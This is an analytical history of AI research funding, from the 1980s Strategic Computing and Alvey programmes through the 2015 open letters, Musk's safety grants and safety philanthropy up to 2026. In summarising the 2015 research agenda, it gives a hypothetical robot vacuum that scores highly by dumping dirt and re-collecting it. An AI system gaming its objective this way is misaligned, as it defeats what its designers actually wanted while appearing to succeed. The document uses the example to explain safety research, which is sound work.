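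Feigenbaum later said that his book had "a huge influence" on this result by winning over congressional staff. Roland and Shiman partly agree. They trace much of the alarm in Congress to the book, and think the argument about Japan did more than any other to sell the programme there. But Kahn had written his first proposal before the book came out, and the meeting that led to MCC took place early in 1982, so Garvey's chronology, in which MCC and Strategic Computing followed within months of the book, is too simple. William Norris, the chairman of Control Data Corporation, called that meeting partly because Michael Dertouzos, a laboratory director at MIT, had been writing to company presidents about Japan. Several people were therefore making the rivalry claim, and it was attracting private money before Feigenbaum and McCorduck published anything together.

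Competition from Japan made the request urgent, but DARPA still had to tell Congress what the money would buy, so Garvey's idea that threats took the place of promises also needs some correction. Members of Congress and their aides told Cooper that they wanted a clear payoff for hundreds of millions of dollars, so he made Kahn add military products with target dates. DARPA promised the Army a vehicle that could drive itself 50 kilometres across country, inspect a target and report back. It also promised an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders plan battles.

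Defence money was also unusually easy to get. Reagan's officials planned to double the military budget within five years, and the build-up became the largest in American peacetime history. Kahn had a good reputation, and his programme took no money from existing projects, so few researchers had a reason to oppose it. DARPA would probably have obtained some of the billion dollars even if Japan had never announced its project. The rivalry claim seems to have made Congress quicker and more generous, but nobody can say by how much.

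In Britain, the government conceived the Alvey programme as a response to Japan, but again there were other influences. Margaret Thatcher disliked intervening in industry, and observers wondered how such a large programme had won her approval. Georghiou reports an allegation that Arnold Weinstock, head of the electronics company GEC, persuaded her to support it. GEC was one of the leading participants, so Weinstock had a commercial interest in the programme as well as any concern about Japan. AI researchers renamed their subject "intelligent knowledge-based systems" to escape the reputation that Lighthill's review had given it.

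Garvey suggests that the American programme's budget then inspired the even larger ESPRIT. This is doubtful, because his source for ESPRIT's budget is a magazine from November 1983, the month before Congress funded Strategic Computing. The Europeans may have known of DARPA's plans, but they could also have been responding directly to Japan.

### What happened to American AI funding

The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing, gives federal spending on AI research from 1984 to 1988, with and without Strategic Computing. The difference is the part of that programme's spending classed as AI research. The figures are in millions of dollars.

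| Year | Without Strategic Computing | With Strategic Computing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 57 | 106 | 49 |
| 1985 | 94 | 157 | 63 |
| 1986 | 136 | 252 | 116 |
| 1987 | 165 | 257 | 92 |
| 1988 | 159 | 274 | 115 |

Total spending grew by $168 million in four years, and about three fifths of the increase came from outside Strategic Computing. Some of that outside spending may also have been a response to Japan. But the Army, Navy and Air Force were starting their own AI efforts, and civilian agencies increased their spending on basic AI research from $12 million to $35 million.

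The larger totals overstate how much money went to AI. The difference for 1986, $116 million, equals the whole Strategic Computing allocation that Roland and Shiman report for that year, which also covered chips and parallel computers. They put the budget for its AI technology programme at about $20 million. The self-driving vehicle and the other military applications also used AI, so the true figure is somewhere between the two.

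Applied work also rose from 58 to 69 per cent of total funding when Strategic Computing is included. Basic research nearly doubled, from $44 million to $86 million, but researchers who wanted to study intelligence for its own sake gained less from the boom than the totals suggest.

### The bust

In 1984, while the money was still arriving, the main American AI conference held a panel on whether it would last. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records the discussion. The chairman, Drew McDermott of Yale (not the McDermott who designed XCON), described a worst case in which, five years later, Strategic Computing had collapsed because "autonomous vehicles fail to roll", the Fifth Generation had come to nothing, every start-up had failed, and researchers were renaming their projects because nobody would fund anything connected with AI. He said that some people called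 this an "AI Winter", and that he did not think it very likely.

Roger Schank, also of Yale, expected the trouble to start in large companies. Many had set up AI groups staffed by people with little training in the subject. He thought these companies would be disappointed by the results and their presidents would then complain to senior Pentagon officials. DARPA's representative, Ronald Ohlander, was more optimistic. He thought government agencies had realistic expectations and, once they started funding AI, would probably continue for some time.

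The companies did run into trouble. Expert systems relied on rules written by their builders, and someone had to rewrite those rules when products or practices changed. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Few other companies could afford that, especially as a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages. The makers of Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for AI programs, also lost their market because general-purpose workstations from Sun Microsystems and others improved so quickly. Those manufacturers might have failed even if expert systems had worked well.

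DARPA had counted on faster computers to make expert systems much more capable. According to passages from Roland and Shiman's book quoted in *ARPA and SCI*, a review of it, existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second, while DARPA wanted 30,000 rules and 12,000 a second. The hardware arrived, but nobody found a practical way to write and organise so many rules. In 1987 Jack Schwartz, the new head of DARPA's computing office, moved to end its contracts with IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, two companies that were supposed to produce expert-system tools for general use.

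At the end of that year DARPA also gave up its self-driving vehicle. Shadows, patches of new asphalt and low autumn sun had confused the vision system. In the programme's second phase, DARPA stopped treating machine intelligence as a separate goal, made it part of "software", and turned increasingly to fast numerical computing for science and engineering.

The timing of the cuts suggests they were not simply punishment for failure. Strategic Computing lost funding in 1986, before most of these disappointments, because Congress was reducing military research and a new deficit law required cuts across the government. DARPA's leaders also had other priorities, including anti-tank weapons and an aerospace plane. The programme's funding then recovered to $132 million in 1988, its highest annual allocation, just after DARPA abandoned the vehicle. Total federal AI funding also reached its highest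 level of the period that year.

The decline in funding is clearer in later years. High-performance computing split off from Strategic Computing after 1988 and took much of its budget. DARPA's information sciences budget, which included its basic AI research, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

Public interest fell further. Haigh found from Google's word counts for English-language books that "expert systems" had become as common as "artificial intelligence" in the late 1980s. Use of both phrases dropped sharply in the 1990s, and by 2010 "artificial intelligence" appeared less than a third as often as at its peak. Word counts do not measure research, and Haigh notes that AI funding and publications in South Korea kept rising in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The National Research Council cites a 1997 estimate that more than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems were in use,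 and adds that developers were building small ones into other software.

In Britain, claims about foreign rivalry had helped Alvey get its funding. Georghiou's team found that the programme met most of its technical aims and strengthened university research, but that few companies were able or willing to use the results. One project was delayed because its contract required British computers, which someone involved considered far worse than the available alternatives. The leading British electronics firms continued to lose ground, and Georghiou thinks the sense of underachievement contributed to a second AI winter in Britain.

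### Warnings about military AI

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) grew out of an electronic discussion group that began at a Xerox research centre in California in October 1981. Its members worried about nuclear war and the part computers might play in starting one. They incorporated CPSR in March 1983, two weeks before Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, his plan to defend against nuclear missiles.

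CPSR soon turned to Strategic Computing as well. Its members argued that the programme was designed to produce "killer robots", and that even people working on chips or theories of cognition would be contributing to them. They thought the Army's scouting vehicle could easily become a robot tank. Such a tank would have to tell enemies from friendly troops and children, and they doubted that any foreseeable AI could do so. Their greatest fear was an automated missile defence. Nobody knew how to write such a complicated program without errors, and they thought an error might start a nuclear war.

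CPSR feared that the military would trust machines that were not capable enough, whereas later warnings were about machines that become too capable. Severo Ornstein, one of its founders, said AI had been "full of false promises and hype". DARPA's promises added to CPSR's alarm, because it believed that officers who accepted them might hand over decisions that computers could not make safely.

Senators Paul Tsongas and Joseph Biden raised a similar concern when Cooper testified about missile defence. They asked whether a president would have time to make an informed decision before an automated system responded to an apparent Soviet launch. Cooper dismissed the question as hypothetical, and the exchange became so heated that Biden told him he did not want the programme "in the hands of a man like you". CPSR's members also decided that they did not want Cooper in charge of Strategic Computing.

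There is no sign that any of this reduced the budget. In 1985 the Senate Armed Services Committee recommended cutting $42 million from the $142 million requested for the following year, but other senators had the money restored. Roland and Shiman attribute the cuts that did happen to the deficit and DARPA's competing projects, without mentioning fear of autonomous weapons.

CPSR may even have helped the programme. Roland and Shiman write that CPSR's opposition had enhanced the programme's "credibility in the Pentagon". Cooper needed the support of officers who had little interest in chip design, and they liked the idea of the fighting machines CPSR described. Roland and Shiman do not estimate how much this affected funding, and the military build-up would have favoured the programme anyway.

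In 1984 DARPA handed over much of its missile-defence research, including work on radiation-resistant chips, to a new Pentagon office. Cooper did this because he doubted that the technology would work in his lifetime and didn't want it to take money from his other projects. The research continued under the missile-defence budget. The transfer therefore wasn't the success for CPSR that it might appear to be.

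The rivalry claim had a practical advantage over the warning because almost everyone who could act on it would gain. DARPA would get a larger budget, universities and companies would get contracts, and members of Congress could say they had stood up to Japan. CPSR was asking many of the same people to turn the money down. Most did not, and both established laboratories and start-ups applied for contracts.

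A single case cannot show that warnings never affect budgets. CPSR was small and new, and it was opposing a military programme during an exceptional military expansion. The budget might have grown slightly faster without CPSR's opposition, though the Pentagon's reaction makes a large effect unlikely.

The 1984 panel had also discussed public fear. Mitchell Waldrop, a reporter for *Science*, had just spent several days answering questions about AI from the public. He found that their fears of surveillance, unemployment and loss of control were as strong as their exaggerated hopes, and he urged researchers to take a position on these problems. Schank, who spoke next, said the general public's beliefs were not an issue. He thought government support depended on whether big companies believed they were getting anything for their money.

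## The 2015 open letters and the first safety grants

In 1984 Waldrop had urged AI researchers to take a position on the public's fears about their work. Their professional society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), did so in 2008, when its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel on the field's long-term future. The panel mostly tried to reassure the public. But in 2015 at least eight of its 25 members signed an open letter calling for more research on making AI safe, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, pledged $10 million for that research. By the end of the year a Washington think tank was predicting that warnings about AI could cut off the field's funding.

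### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

AAAI asked the panel to consider "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures", including the fear that people would lose control of intelligent machines. The panel's members were established researchers, including Andrew Ng, who complained in 2023 about exaggerated fear of AI. After several months of discussion, they met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had agreed on guidelines for genetic engineering in 1975.

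Horvitz thought the field had to respond to technology enthusiasts and worried people, who were talking loudly about intelligent machines. He said in The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) that "sooner or later we would have to make some sort of statement", and he compared some of their ideas to religious belief in the Rapture. Paul Berg, who had organised the 1975 meeting, advised scientists to talk to the public early. He said that both sides in the argument over genetically modified food had become so entrenched that they talked past each other.

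That August, the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), published an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. They wrote that members were generally sceptical about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers would design ever more intelligent computers, and about any large-scale loss of control. They observed that predictions of utopia and catastrophe both frightened people because both involved radical change. The group that had studied these fears suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists were comfortable, and pointing to AI's benefits and to nearer-term problems such as privacy and criminal misuse.

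But the members also agreed that more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex computer systems would be valuable. They were therefore recommending a kind of safety research while advising their colleagues to play down the most alarming reason for it. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces the longer project of that name back to the panel.

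Bart Selman of Cornell University, the panel's other chair, later said there was no great urgency in 2009. Warnings came from outside AI, and researchers found them too alarmist. The slides for Selman's talk *Intelligence Explosion* say that five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because of progress in machine perception. After more than fifty years, computers were starting to see and hear, so researchers could connect their existing methods for planning and reasoning to the real world. He also mentioned the success of deep learning, which trains large neural networks on a great deal of data, and commercial interest from companies such as Google, Facebook and Baidu.

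This is one participant's account, and Selman cites no survey to support it. If he is right, technical progress did more than the warnings to make researchers take the subject seriously. The same progress was attracting investors, so it is hard to separate its effect on funding in the following years from that of the warnings.

### The January letter

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston nonprofit founded the year before, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. The resulting open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is mild. Most of it is about AI's progress and potential benefits, including an end to disease and poverty. The signatories recommended more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", so that people could enjoy these benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". They did not say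 what the pitfalls were, mention extinction or superintelligence, or ask anyone to stop or slow down.

The letter therefore barely counts as a warning. The alarming statements of the period came from elsewhere, such as Musk's remark about "summoning the demon" and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. If the letter raised money, that is evidence that a polite request for research can attract funding when many experts support it, and much weaker evidence about whether frightening people can.

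The mild wording helps explain the range of people who signed. The list begins with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, and includes AAAI's president, the founders of DeepMind, and the deep-learning researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Bostrom signed, as did Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had worried about superintelligence for years. Jensen Huang of Nvidia also signed, though he later complained that talk of the end of the world scares off investors.

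Many of the signatories also had something to gain, since they were researchers asking for more research, and a few soon received some of the money. Russell and Francesca Rossi, the president of the main international AI conference, sat on FLI's scientific advisory board, signed the letter and won grants from the programme that followed, although a review panel chose the winners. This doesn't make their concern insincere, but it does mean that signing required very little sacrifice from an AI researcher, unlike refusing military contracts, as Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility had asked researchers to do in the 1980s.

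### What the signatories wanted to study

In a longer paper with the same title as the letter, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) set out the research they had in mind. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, was FLI's president, and Daniel Dewey was a researcher at Oxford. The three had circulated the original version widely, and they thanked Horvitz, Selman and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, among others, for commenting.

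The short-term part of the agenda included forecasting which jobs machines would take over, deciding who is liable when a self-driving car crashes, and protecting privacy. It also had a four-part technical programme. Verification means proving that a system has certain properties ("Did I build the system right?"). Validity means making sure that a system with those properties does not still behave badly ("Did I build the right system?"). Security means preventing outsiders from manipulating the system, and control means keeping people able to correct it once it is running.

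The difference between verification and validity is clear in a typical proof, where an engineer shows that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, the system's behaviour will satisfy requirements ψ. Such a proof can be correct and still fail to protect anyone, because the assumptions may be false or the requirements badly chosen. Engineers might prove that a car stops for every pedestrian, on the assumption that it detects them all, and then fog hides one. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is required to clean up as much dirt as possible, when the requirement should have been a clean floor. If the robot can also empty its container, it will do best by continually dumping the dirt on the floor and collecting it again.

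The long-term part dealt with systems that might surpass people at most mental tasks. The paper's case for funding this work did not depend on such machines being close. Researchers disagreed widely about the chances, but few would confidently call them negligible, and experts had been wrong before. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Russell and colleagues thought a small probability of superhuman AI justified "a modest investment" in safety, just as a small probability of a house fire justifies buying insurance.

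"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" called its agenda a natural continuation of the AAAI panel's work, and the research it recommended was similar. The main change was in what researchers were prepared to say in public. The panel had proposed telling people that radical outcomes were unlikely, while the new paper used the same outcomes as a reason for funding.

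### The July letter against autonomous weapons

FLI hosted a second open letter that year, which people often confuse with the January one. More than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers released the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (Future of Life Institute, 2015) on 28 July at an international AI conference in Buenos Aires. The *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* warned that weapons able to select and attack targets without human intervention were years away, not decades, and would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap, common and available to terrorists. It called for a ban on offensive weapons of this kind "beyond meaningful human control". By the following January, 3,037 researchers in the field and more than 17,000 other people had signed, according to Stop Killer Robots.

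Unlike the January letter, the July letter was plainly a warning, and it called for a ban instead of research. In the January agenda, a ban on autonomous weapons had still been a topic for study, including whether autonomy could be defined precisely enough and whether a ban could be enforced. The July letter did not affect the grants described below, because FLI had announced the winners four weeks earlier.

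The July signatories, however, wrote that most AI researchers did not want others to tarnish their field by building autonomous weapons, which could provoke "a major public backlash against AI". Russell had made a similar point in Geneva that April, when he told diplomats that AI researchers were beginning to see the prospect of such weapons as damaging to their reputation (Human Rights Watch, 2015).

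The think tank ITIF also feared a backlash, but it blamed the people giving the warnings. The signatories thought the weapons would cause the backlash and that warning against them would help protect the field. They compared themselves to chemists and biologists, who had supported treaties against chemical and biological weapons. Russell and Tegmark later added that those bans had not stopped chemistry and biology from flourishing. The comparison is encouraging but loose. A government can ban nerve gas without restricting most of chemistry, but the technologies in an autonomous weapon, such as face recognition, have many ordinary uses, as Selman had pointed out.

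### Musk's $10 million

Musk announced his gift on 15 January 2015. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said (Siegel, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*). "I agree with them, so I'm today committing $10M." FLI also said that Musk started the programme because he saw such widespread agreement (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*).

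Musk gave this explanation on the day of the gift, but he gave it in a press announcement and was not a neutral reader of the letter. He had signed it and attended the conference, and CSER (2015), Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, describes him as one of its advisers. He was evidently already worried about AI and might have given money to the cause without the letter. The support of so many mainstream researchers probably influenced the form of the gift more than his decision to give. The gift funded an open competition, with most of the money meant for technical research.

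FLI planned to award about $6 million in the first round and invited short proposals. On 30 March, Tegmark (2015) reported in *AI grant results* that FLI had received about 300 applications requesting a total of about $100 million, despite "the short notice and unusual topic". FLI invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals. On 1 July it named 37 winners, about one in eight applicants, who were to share about $7 million, or about 7 per cent of the money requested.

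The extra money came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation created by the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures. It had made AI risk a priority in March 2015. In its account of the grant, Open Philanthropy says that Musk's contribution to this round was capped at $6 million and that its staff thought good proposals would go unfunded at that level. It gave $1,186,000. The two sums add up to almost $7.2 million, but the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, a later summary, puts the total at $6.5 million. The July announcement described planned awards, so the final payments may have been smaller.

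The largest grant in the announcement was to go to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre for policy and technical research. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* puts it at $1.5 million, about a fifth of the total, and also mentions $136,000 for a study of how to keep AI weapons under human control. Other teams set out to infer what people want by watching their behaviour, to make AI systems explain their decisions, or to estimate when machines might match human abilities. Tom Dietterich, then AAAI's president, received a grant to study how a learning system can detect that it is in a situation its designers never anticipated.

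Some of the grant money, which came from a donor famous for warning about AI, went to researchers who thought the warnings had gone too far. They proposed a one-day summit in Washington on AI and the future of work, sponsored by the Computing Research Association, to replace what they called the "typically-alarmist and over-the-top accounts" in the mainstream media. They chose the city so that policymakers and the heads of funding agencies would come.

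Researchers responded quickly when FLI offered to pay for safety research, sending three hundred applications in about two months, but that response doesn't establish that $100 million worth of good research was waiting. FLI had given Open Philanthropy an estimate, based on reviewers' opinions, of how many strong proposals the first round contained. Open Philanthropy's staff found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate had implied. Open Philanthropy noted that frank communication was harder because FLI was describing the proposals to an organisation from which it also needed to raise money.

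The programme's terms also put some applicants off. FLI told finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance, and universities could take no more than 15 per cent for overheads. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy they were thinking of withdrawing. They stayed, but some strong teams at leading institutions left between the rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that this was part of the reason why deep learning, the technique driving progress in the field, was under-represented among the winners.

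### What the grants changed

A year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy published an evaluation in which it was unusually frank about what it did not know. The evaluation was not independent, since Open Philanthropy was judging its own grant and FLI's staff reviewed the text before publication. Dewey, whose opinions it reports, had helped FLI run the competition before joining Open Philanthropy.

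FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers by the grantees and 87 workshops that they had organised or taken part in. Open Philanthropy offered these numbers as a rough guide to how many researchers had encountered AI safety ideas. The numbers are little help in judging whether the programme caused the work, because they do not distinguish papers by researchers who changed fields from papers that grantees would have written anyway.

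On that question the evaluation sorted many of the projects into groups.

| Group | Projects | Would the work have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Particularly likely to help the field grow | 4 | No judgement given |
| Promising enough for Open Philanthropy to consider funding itself | 9 | Unlikely |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | Somewhat likely for at least some |
| People and organisations in effective altruism | 8 | Somewhat likely, in similar form |
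| Rationality training and a related summer school | 2 | No judgement given |

Some members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out where donations do the most good, were working on AI risk before the competition. If the groups do not overlap, they account for 29 of the 37 projects. Open Philanthropy thought that only nine of these were unlikely to have happened without the programme, and that up to 14 might have gone ahead in some form. Dewey had little confidence in these judgements because nobody had studied the projects in depth. Even so, counting the full $7 million as new safety research would be a mistake.

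Open Philanthropy also tried to work out what its $1,186,000 had achieved. When it decided to contribute, about eight of the eventual winners ranked too low to receive anything. In 2015 it had thought FLI was very unlikely to fund these projects without its help, but in the evaluation it was less sure, and thought FLI might have funded some of them by making the other grants smaller. Six of the eight had gone fairly well in their first year, and two had made less progress than expected.

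Open Philanthropy's influence on the selection is easier to trace. Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers and later chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, sat on the review panel. He argued for 11 proposals that his colleagues there believed would otherwise have been rejected in the first round. Ten advanced and four won grants.

The evaluators had also grown more worried that some proposals might address AI safety in name only, while the researchers carried on with work they would have done anyway. They gave no examples or count because they did not want to risk damaging particular grantees' reputations. AI researchers had many reasons to study uncertainty or verification before 2015, and a new fund gave them a reason to describe this work as safety research. Such relabelling would raise the recorded total for safety without changing what anyone did, so it could make a public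 campaign look more successful than it was.

The small size of the grants might have made this worse. Many projects ran for three years on an average of around $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected one graduate student to cost. Hiring someone new for that is difficult, but the money is useful to a laboratory that already has students working on something similar.

Open Philanthropy believed the programme had also made AI safety seem more legitimate to other researchers, though it did not know by how much. It thought its own contribution to this effect was probably small, because the competition would have gone ahead without it.

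### The National Science Foundation's call for proposals

On 28 August 2015 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) invited researchers to seek public funding for work on AI systems that monitor and assess themselves. The NSF's *Dear Colleague Letter* (2015) explained that a robust system must detect its own limits, predict when it will fail and act accordingly. The topics included self-diagnosis, keeping a system reliable after people start using it, and correcting it when it misbehaves.

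Open Philanthropy believed that an NSF programme director, Hector Munoz-Avila, had contacted Russell partly because of the January letter, and that Russell had argued for language similar to that in FLI's own call for proposals. It was unsure whether the grants competition had also prompted the contact, and does not say who told it about the contact. The NSF document confirms part of this account, since it lists Munoz-Avila as a contact and its topics overlap with the FLI agenda. But it does not mention Russell or the January letter, and attributes the call to growing interest among researchers already in the programme.

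It is one of the clearest cases of a public statement about AI reaching a government funder. But the NSF said its call was "neither a special competition nor a new program". It would judge the proposals against all the others submitted to its existing Robust Intelligence programme and pay for them from the same budget. The letter therefore added nothing to the NSF's spending on AI through this call. At most it moved some money to safety from other AI research, and only if the NSF funded proposals it would otherwise have turned down.

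Open Philanthropy mentions a second possible effect on government, a DARPA programme on "explainable" AI. The evaluators believed the programme might be related to the interest and press coverage around the grants, but said they had no specific information about a causal connection. There were other reasons to want explainable systems. In 2009 the AAAI panel had recommended research on making AI systems explain their reasoning, and soldiers might well hesitate to rely on a system that cannot explain its advice.

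### Atkinson's prediction

On 21 December 2015 ITIF nominated AI "alarmists" and, separately, campaigners for a ban on killer robots for its mock Luddite Award. Its president, Robert Atkinson, said that continuing the campaign against AI "could potentially dry up funding for AI research", except for money spent on controlling AI instead of enabling it (The Kurzweil Library's *AI ‘alarmists’ nominated for 2015 ‘Luddite Award’* (2015)). He asked what legislator would want to be known as the godfather of the technology that destroyed the human race. Gizmodo Australia also quoted him as saying that full autonomy was "more like a century than a decade" away, so he saw little to gain from worrying about it now.

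The alarmists won with 27 percent of the public vote. *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, published in ACM Ubiquity, criticized ITIF for borrowing a method with a bad record in science. From 1975 to 1988, Senator William Proxmire gave monthly Golden Fleece Awards for wasteful spending, often to government-funded research, and by one account the fear of public ridicule made people less willing to take risks.

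Russell and Tegmark answered Atkinson within three days. They wrote that AI had received "more investment than ever before" since the debate about its risks intensified two years earlier. They cited the billion dollars committed to OpenAI, a new research organisation Musk had helped found, and $15 million from the Leverhulme Foundation for work on keeping AI beneficial. They objected that Atkinson seemed to want researchers to hide risks to protect their funding. They thought the greater threat to AI funding was an accident like the stock market's "Flash Crash" that would destroy public confidence in the technology.

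The FLI grants and the Leverhulme money are not evidence against Atkinson's prediction, because he had made an exception for that kind of funding. To test the prediction, we need to know what happened to AI funding in general.

The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, adds up private investment, acquisitions, share offerings and minority stakes in AI companies around the world. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* and the *AI Index Report 2026* give very different totals for the same years.

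| Year | 2021 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 12.8 | 25.4 |
| 2016 | 17.7 | 33.8 |
| 2017 | 44.1 | 53.7 |
| 2018 | 43.8 | 79.6 |
| 2019 | 48.9 | 103.3 |
| 2020 | 67.9 | 221.9 |

The later edition leaves out more of the smallest companies, so its totals are presumably higher because the database now classifies more deals and firms as AI. Investment still roughly quadruples between 2015 and 2019 in both editions. The editions differ more for 2020, when large acquisitions pushed up the total.

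Russell and Tegmark were right about the funding record, at least as far back as the newer series goes. It starts at $14.6 billion in 2013 and rises every year through 2017, growing by about a third in 2015, another third in 2016, and 59 per cent in 2017. Prominent people kept issuing warnings through these years, so Atkinson cannot say that the campaign stopped before it could do damage. The number of newly funded AI companies did move in the direction he feared, falling after 2017, but investors were putting more money into fewer firms, and nothing in the AI Index connects the fall with fear of AI.

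These figures are an imperfect test, because Atkinson was talking about research and legislators. Our World in Data's *Global external corporate deals involving AI companies, by type* (2026) leaves out public funding, companies' internal research and all publicly traded companies, including the large technology firms. It also includes acquisitions, in which one company may pay billions for another without any new research taking place.

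The best figures for government funding come from the end of the period. According to Lynch, writing for Stanford's AI institute, American civilian agencies initially set aside $973.5 million for AI research and development in 2020. Congressional appropriations and transfers brought the sum to $1.1 billion, and the agencies budgeted $1.5 billion for 2021. Legislators were evidently willing to be associated with AI, but two years of figures don't show how spending had changed since 2015. The corporate totals in the table don't help either, because they are so large that a government could have halved its support for university research without visibly changing them. Stanford HAI puts all American government contracts and grants for AI from 2013 to 2024 at about $20.4 billion, less than the worldwide corporate total for 2015 alone.

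Atkinson's prediction that funding would dry up was wrong. A month after making it, he made a weaker claim, that alarm could discourage "more robust" investment. Growth alone cannot refute this claim, because investment was rising for other reasons, including the technical progress and commercial interest that Selman described, and the warnings might have slowed that growth.

Even a small effect of this kind would be expensive. In the 2026 edition, investment grew by an average of 42 per cent a year from 2015 to 2019. If it would have grown by 45 per cent a year without warnings about AI, the 2019 total would have been about $112 billion instead of $103 billion. The warnings would then have cost AI companies $9 billion in that year alone, more than a thousand times what FLI's programme gave to safety research. If investment would have grown by only 39 per cent a year without the warnings,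 they would have brought money in. The actual totals are the same in both cases, so they cannot show whether the warnings reduced or increased investment.

Russell and Tegmark's reply has the same weakness, because investment could have reached a record despite the debate about risk. Musk took part in both the investment and the debate, which makes the two even harder to separate. When ITIF announced the result of its vote in January 2016, Atkinson conceded that it was hard to think of anyone who invested as much as Musk did to advance AI research.

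## What moves private donors to fund safety research

Elon Musk's $10 million gift in 2015 paid for most of the first grants competition in AI safety. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, also contributed to that competition, and in 2026 it was on course to commit a hundred times the amount of Musk's gift in a single year. In 2023, well-known scientists and executives signed public warnings about extinction, which newspapers around the world reported. But most of the money for safety research comes from donors who were already funding it before 2023, and those who have explained their giving mostly credit reading, private argument and the progress of the technology.

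### How much donors have given

Nobody keeps an official count of AI safety spending, and unofficial estimates differ in what they include. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated total spending in 2017 at about $9 million. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity in the effective altruism movement, counted about $40 million from donors connected with the movement in 2019. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated between $10 million and $50 million for 2020. Large grants can also distort annual totals, because funders often record several years' money at once. Open Philanthropy's 2021 figure, for example, includes $11 million that it gave a Berkeley research centre to spend over five years.

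In February 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, run by Sam Bankman-Fried, launched a large new donor called the Future Fund. By August, the fund's public database listed roughly $32 million for AI safety projects, though some grantees may never have received their money. FTX went bankrupt in November and the fund closed. Many organisations then had to return grants they had received after 11 August.

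This money vanished because of a cryptocurrency fraud, not because anyone had become less worried about AI. The loss came a few months before the public statements of 2023, so comparing funding in 2022 and 2023 would capture the effect of the bankruptcy as well as any effect of the statements.

The best figures for later years come from the largest funder, Coefficient Giving. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) covers technical safety research, security and "fieldbuilding", which means training programmes, events and other ways of bringing people into the field. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders across the field. Manifund, a platform for public grant-making, warns that many of its numbers are best guesses and that some money appears in two rows.

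| Year | $ million | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 9 | all spending on AI safety | Centre for Effective Altruism |
| 2019 | 40 | donors connected with effective altruism | 80,000 Hours |
| 2020 | 10–50 | work on reducing AI risk | Ord |
| 2022 | 32 | FTX Future Fund only, to August | the fund's database |
| 2023 | 46 | Open Philanthropy only, AI safety | its public grants |
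| 2024 | 168 | Coefficient only, wider definition | Coefficient Giving |
| 2025 | 351 | Coefficient only, wider definition | Coefficient Giving |
| 2025 | about 570 | all listed funders | sum of Manifund's rows |
| 2026 | over 1,000 | Coefficient only, expected | Coefficient Giving |
| 2026 | about 1,850 | all listed funders, expected | sum of Manifund's rows |

Some of the increase from $46 million to $168 million, which looks like a response to the publicity of 2023, comes from a change of definition, because the second figure includes security and field-building. Definitions matter even more for 2025. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) starts from a strict baseline of $220 million for the entire field, well below what Coefficient alone reports for that year.

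The 2026 figures also mix promises with spending. In August 2026 Coefficient committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025, but its recent grants include more than $70 million for the laboratory Redwood Research to spend over two years and $68 million for the research group Epoch AI to spend over three. Manifund's figure of $100 million for Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, is the most Macroscopic plans to give to all its causes, including animal welfare. The $200 million figure for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, comes from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down.

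These totals exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, as well as some very large gifts that the recipients have mostly not passed on. FLI, which ran the 2015 competition, received cryptocurrency worth $665 million in 2021 but lists only $7.08 million in grants for 2025. Manifund also runs Trace, a database of individual grants, but AI software assigned most of its cause labels, and its compilers guessed the totals for funders that don't report any. We can safely conclude only that giving grew from millions to hundreds of millions of dollars a year in about a decade, and probably at least doubled between 2025 and 2026.

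### What persuaded the largest donors

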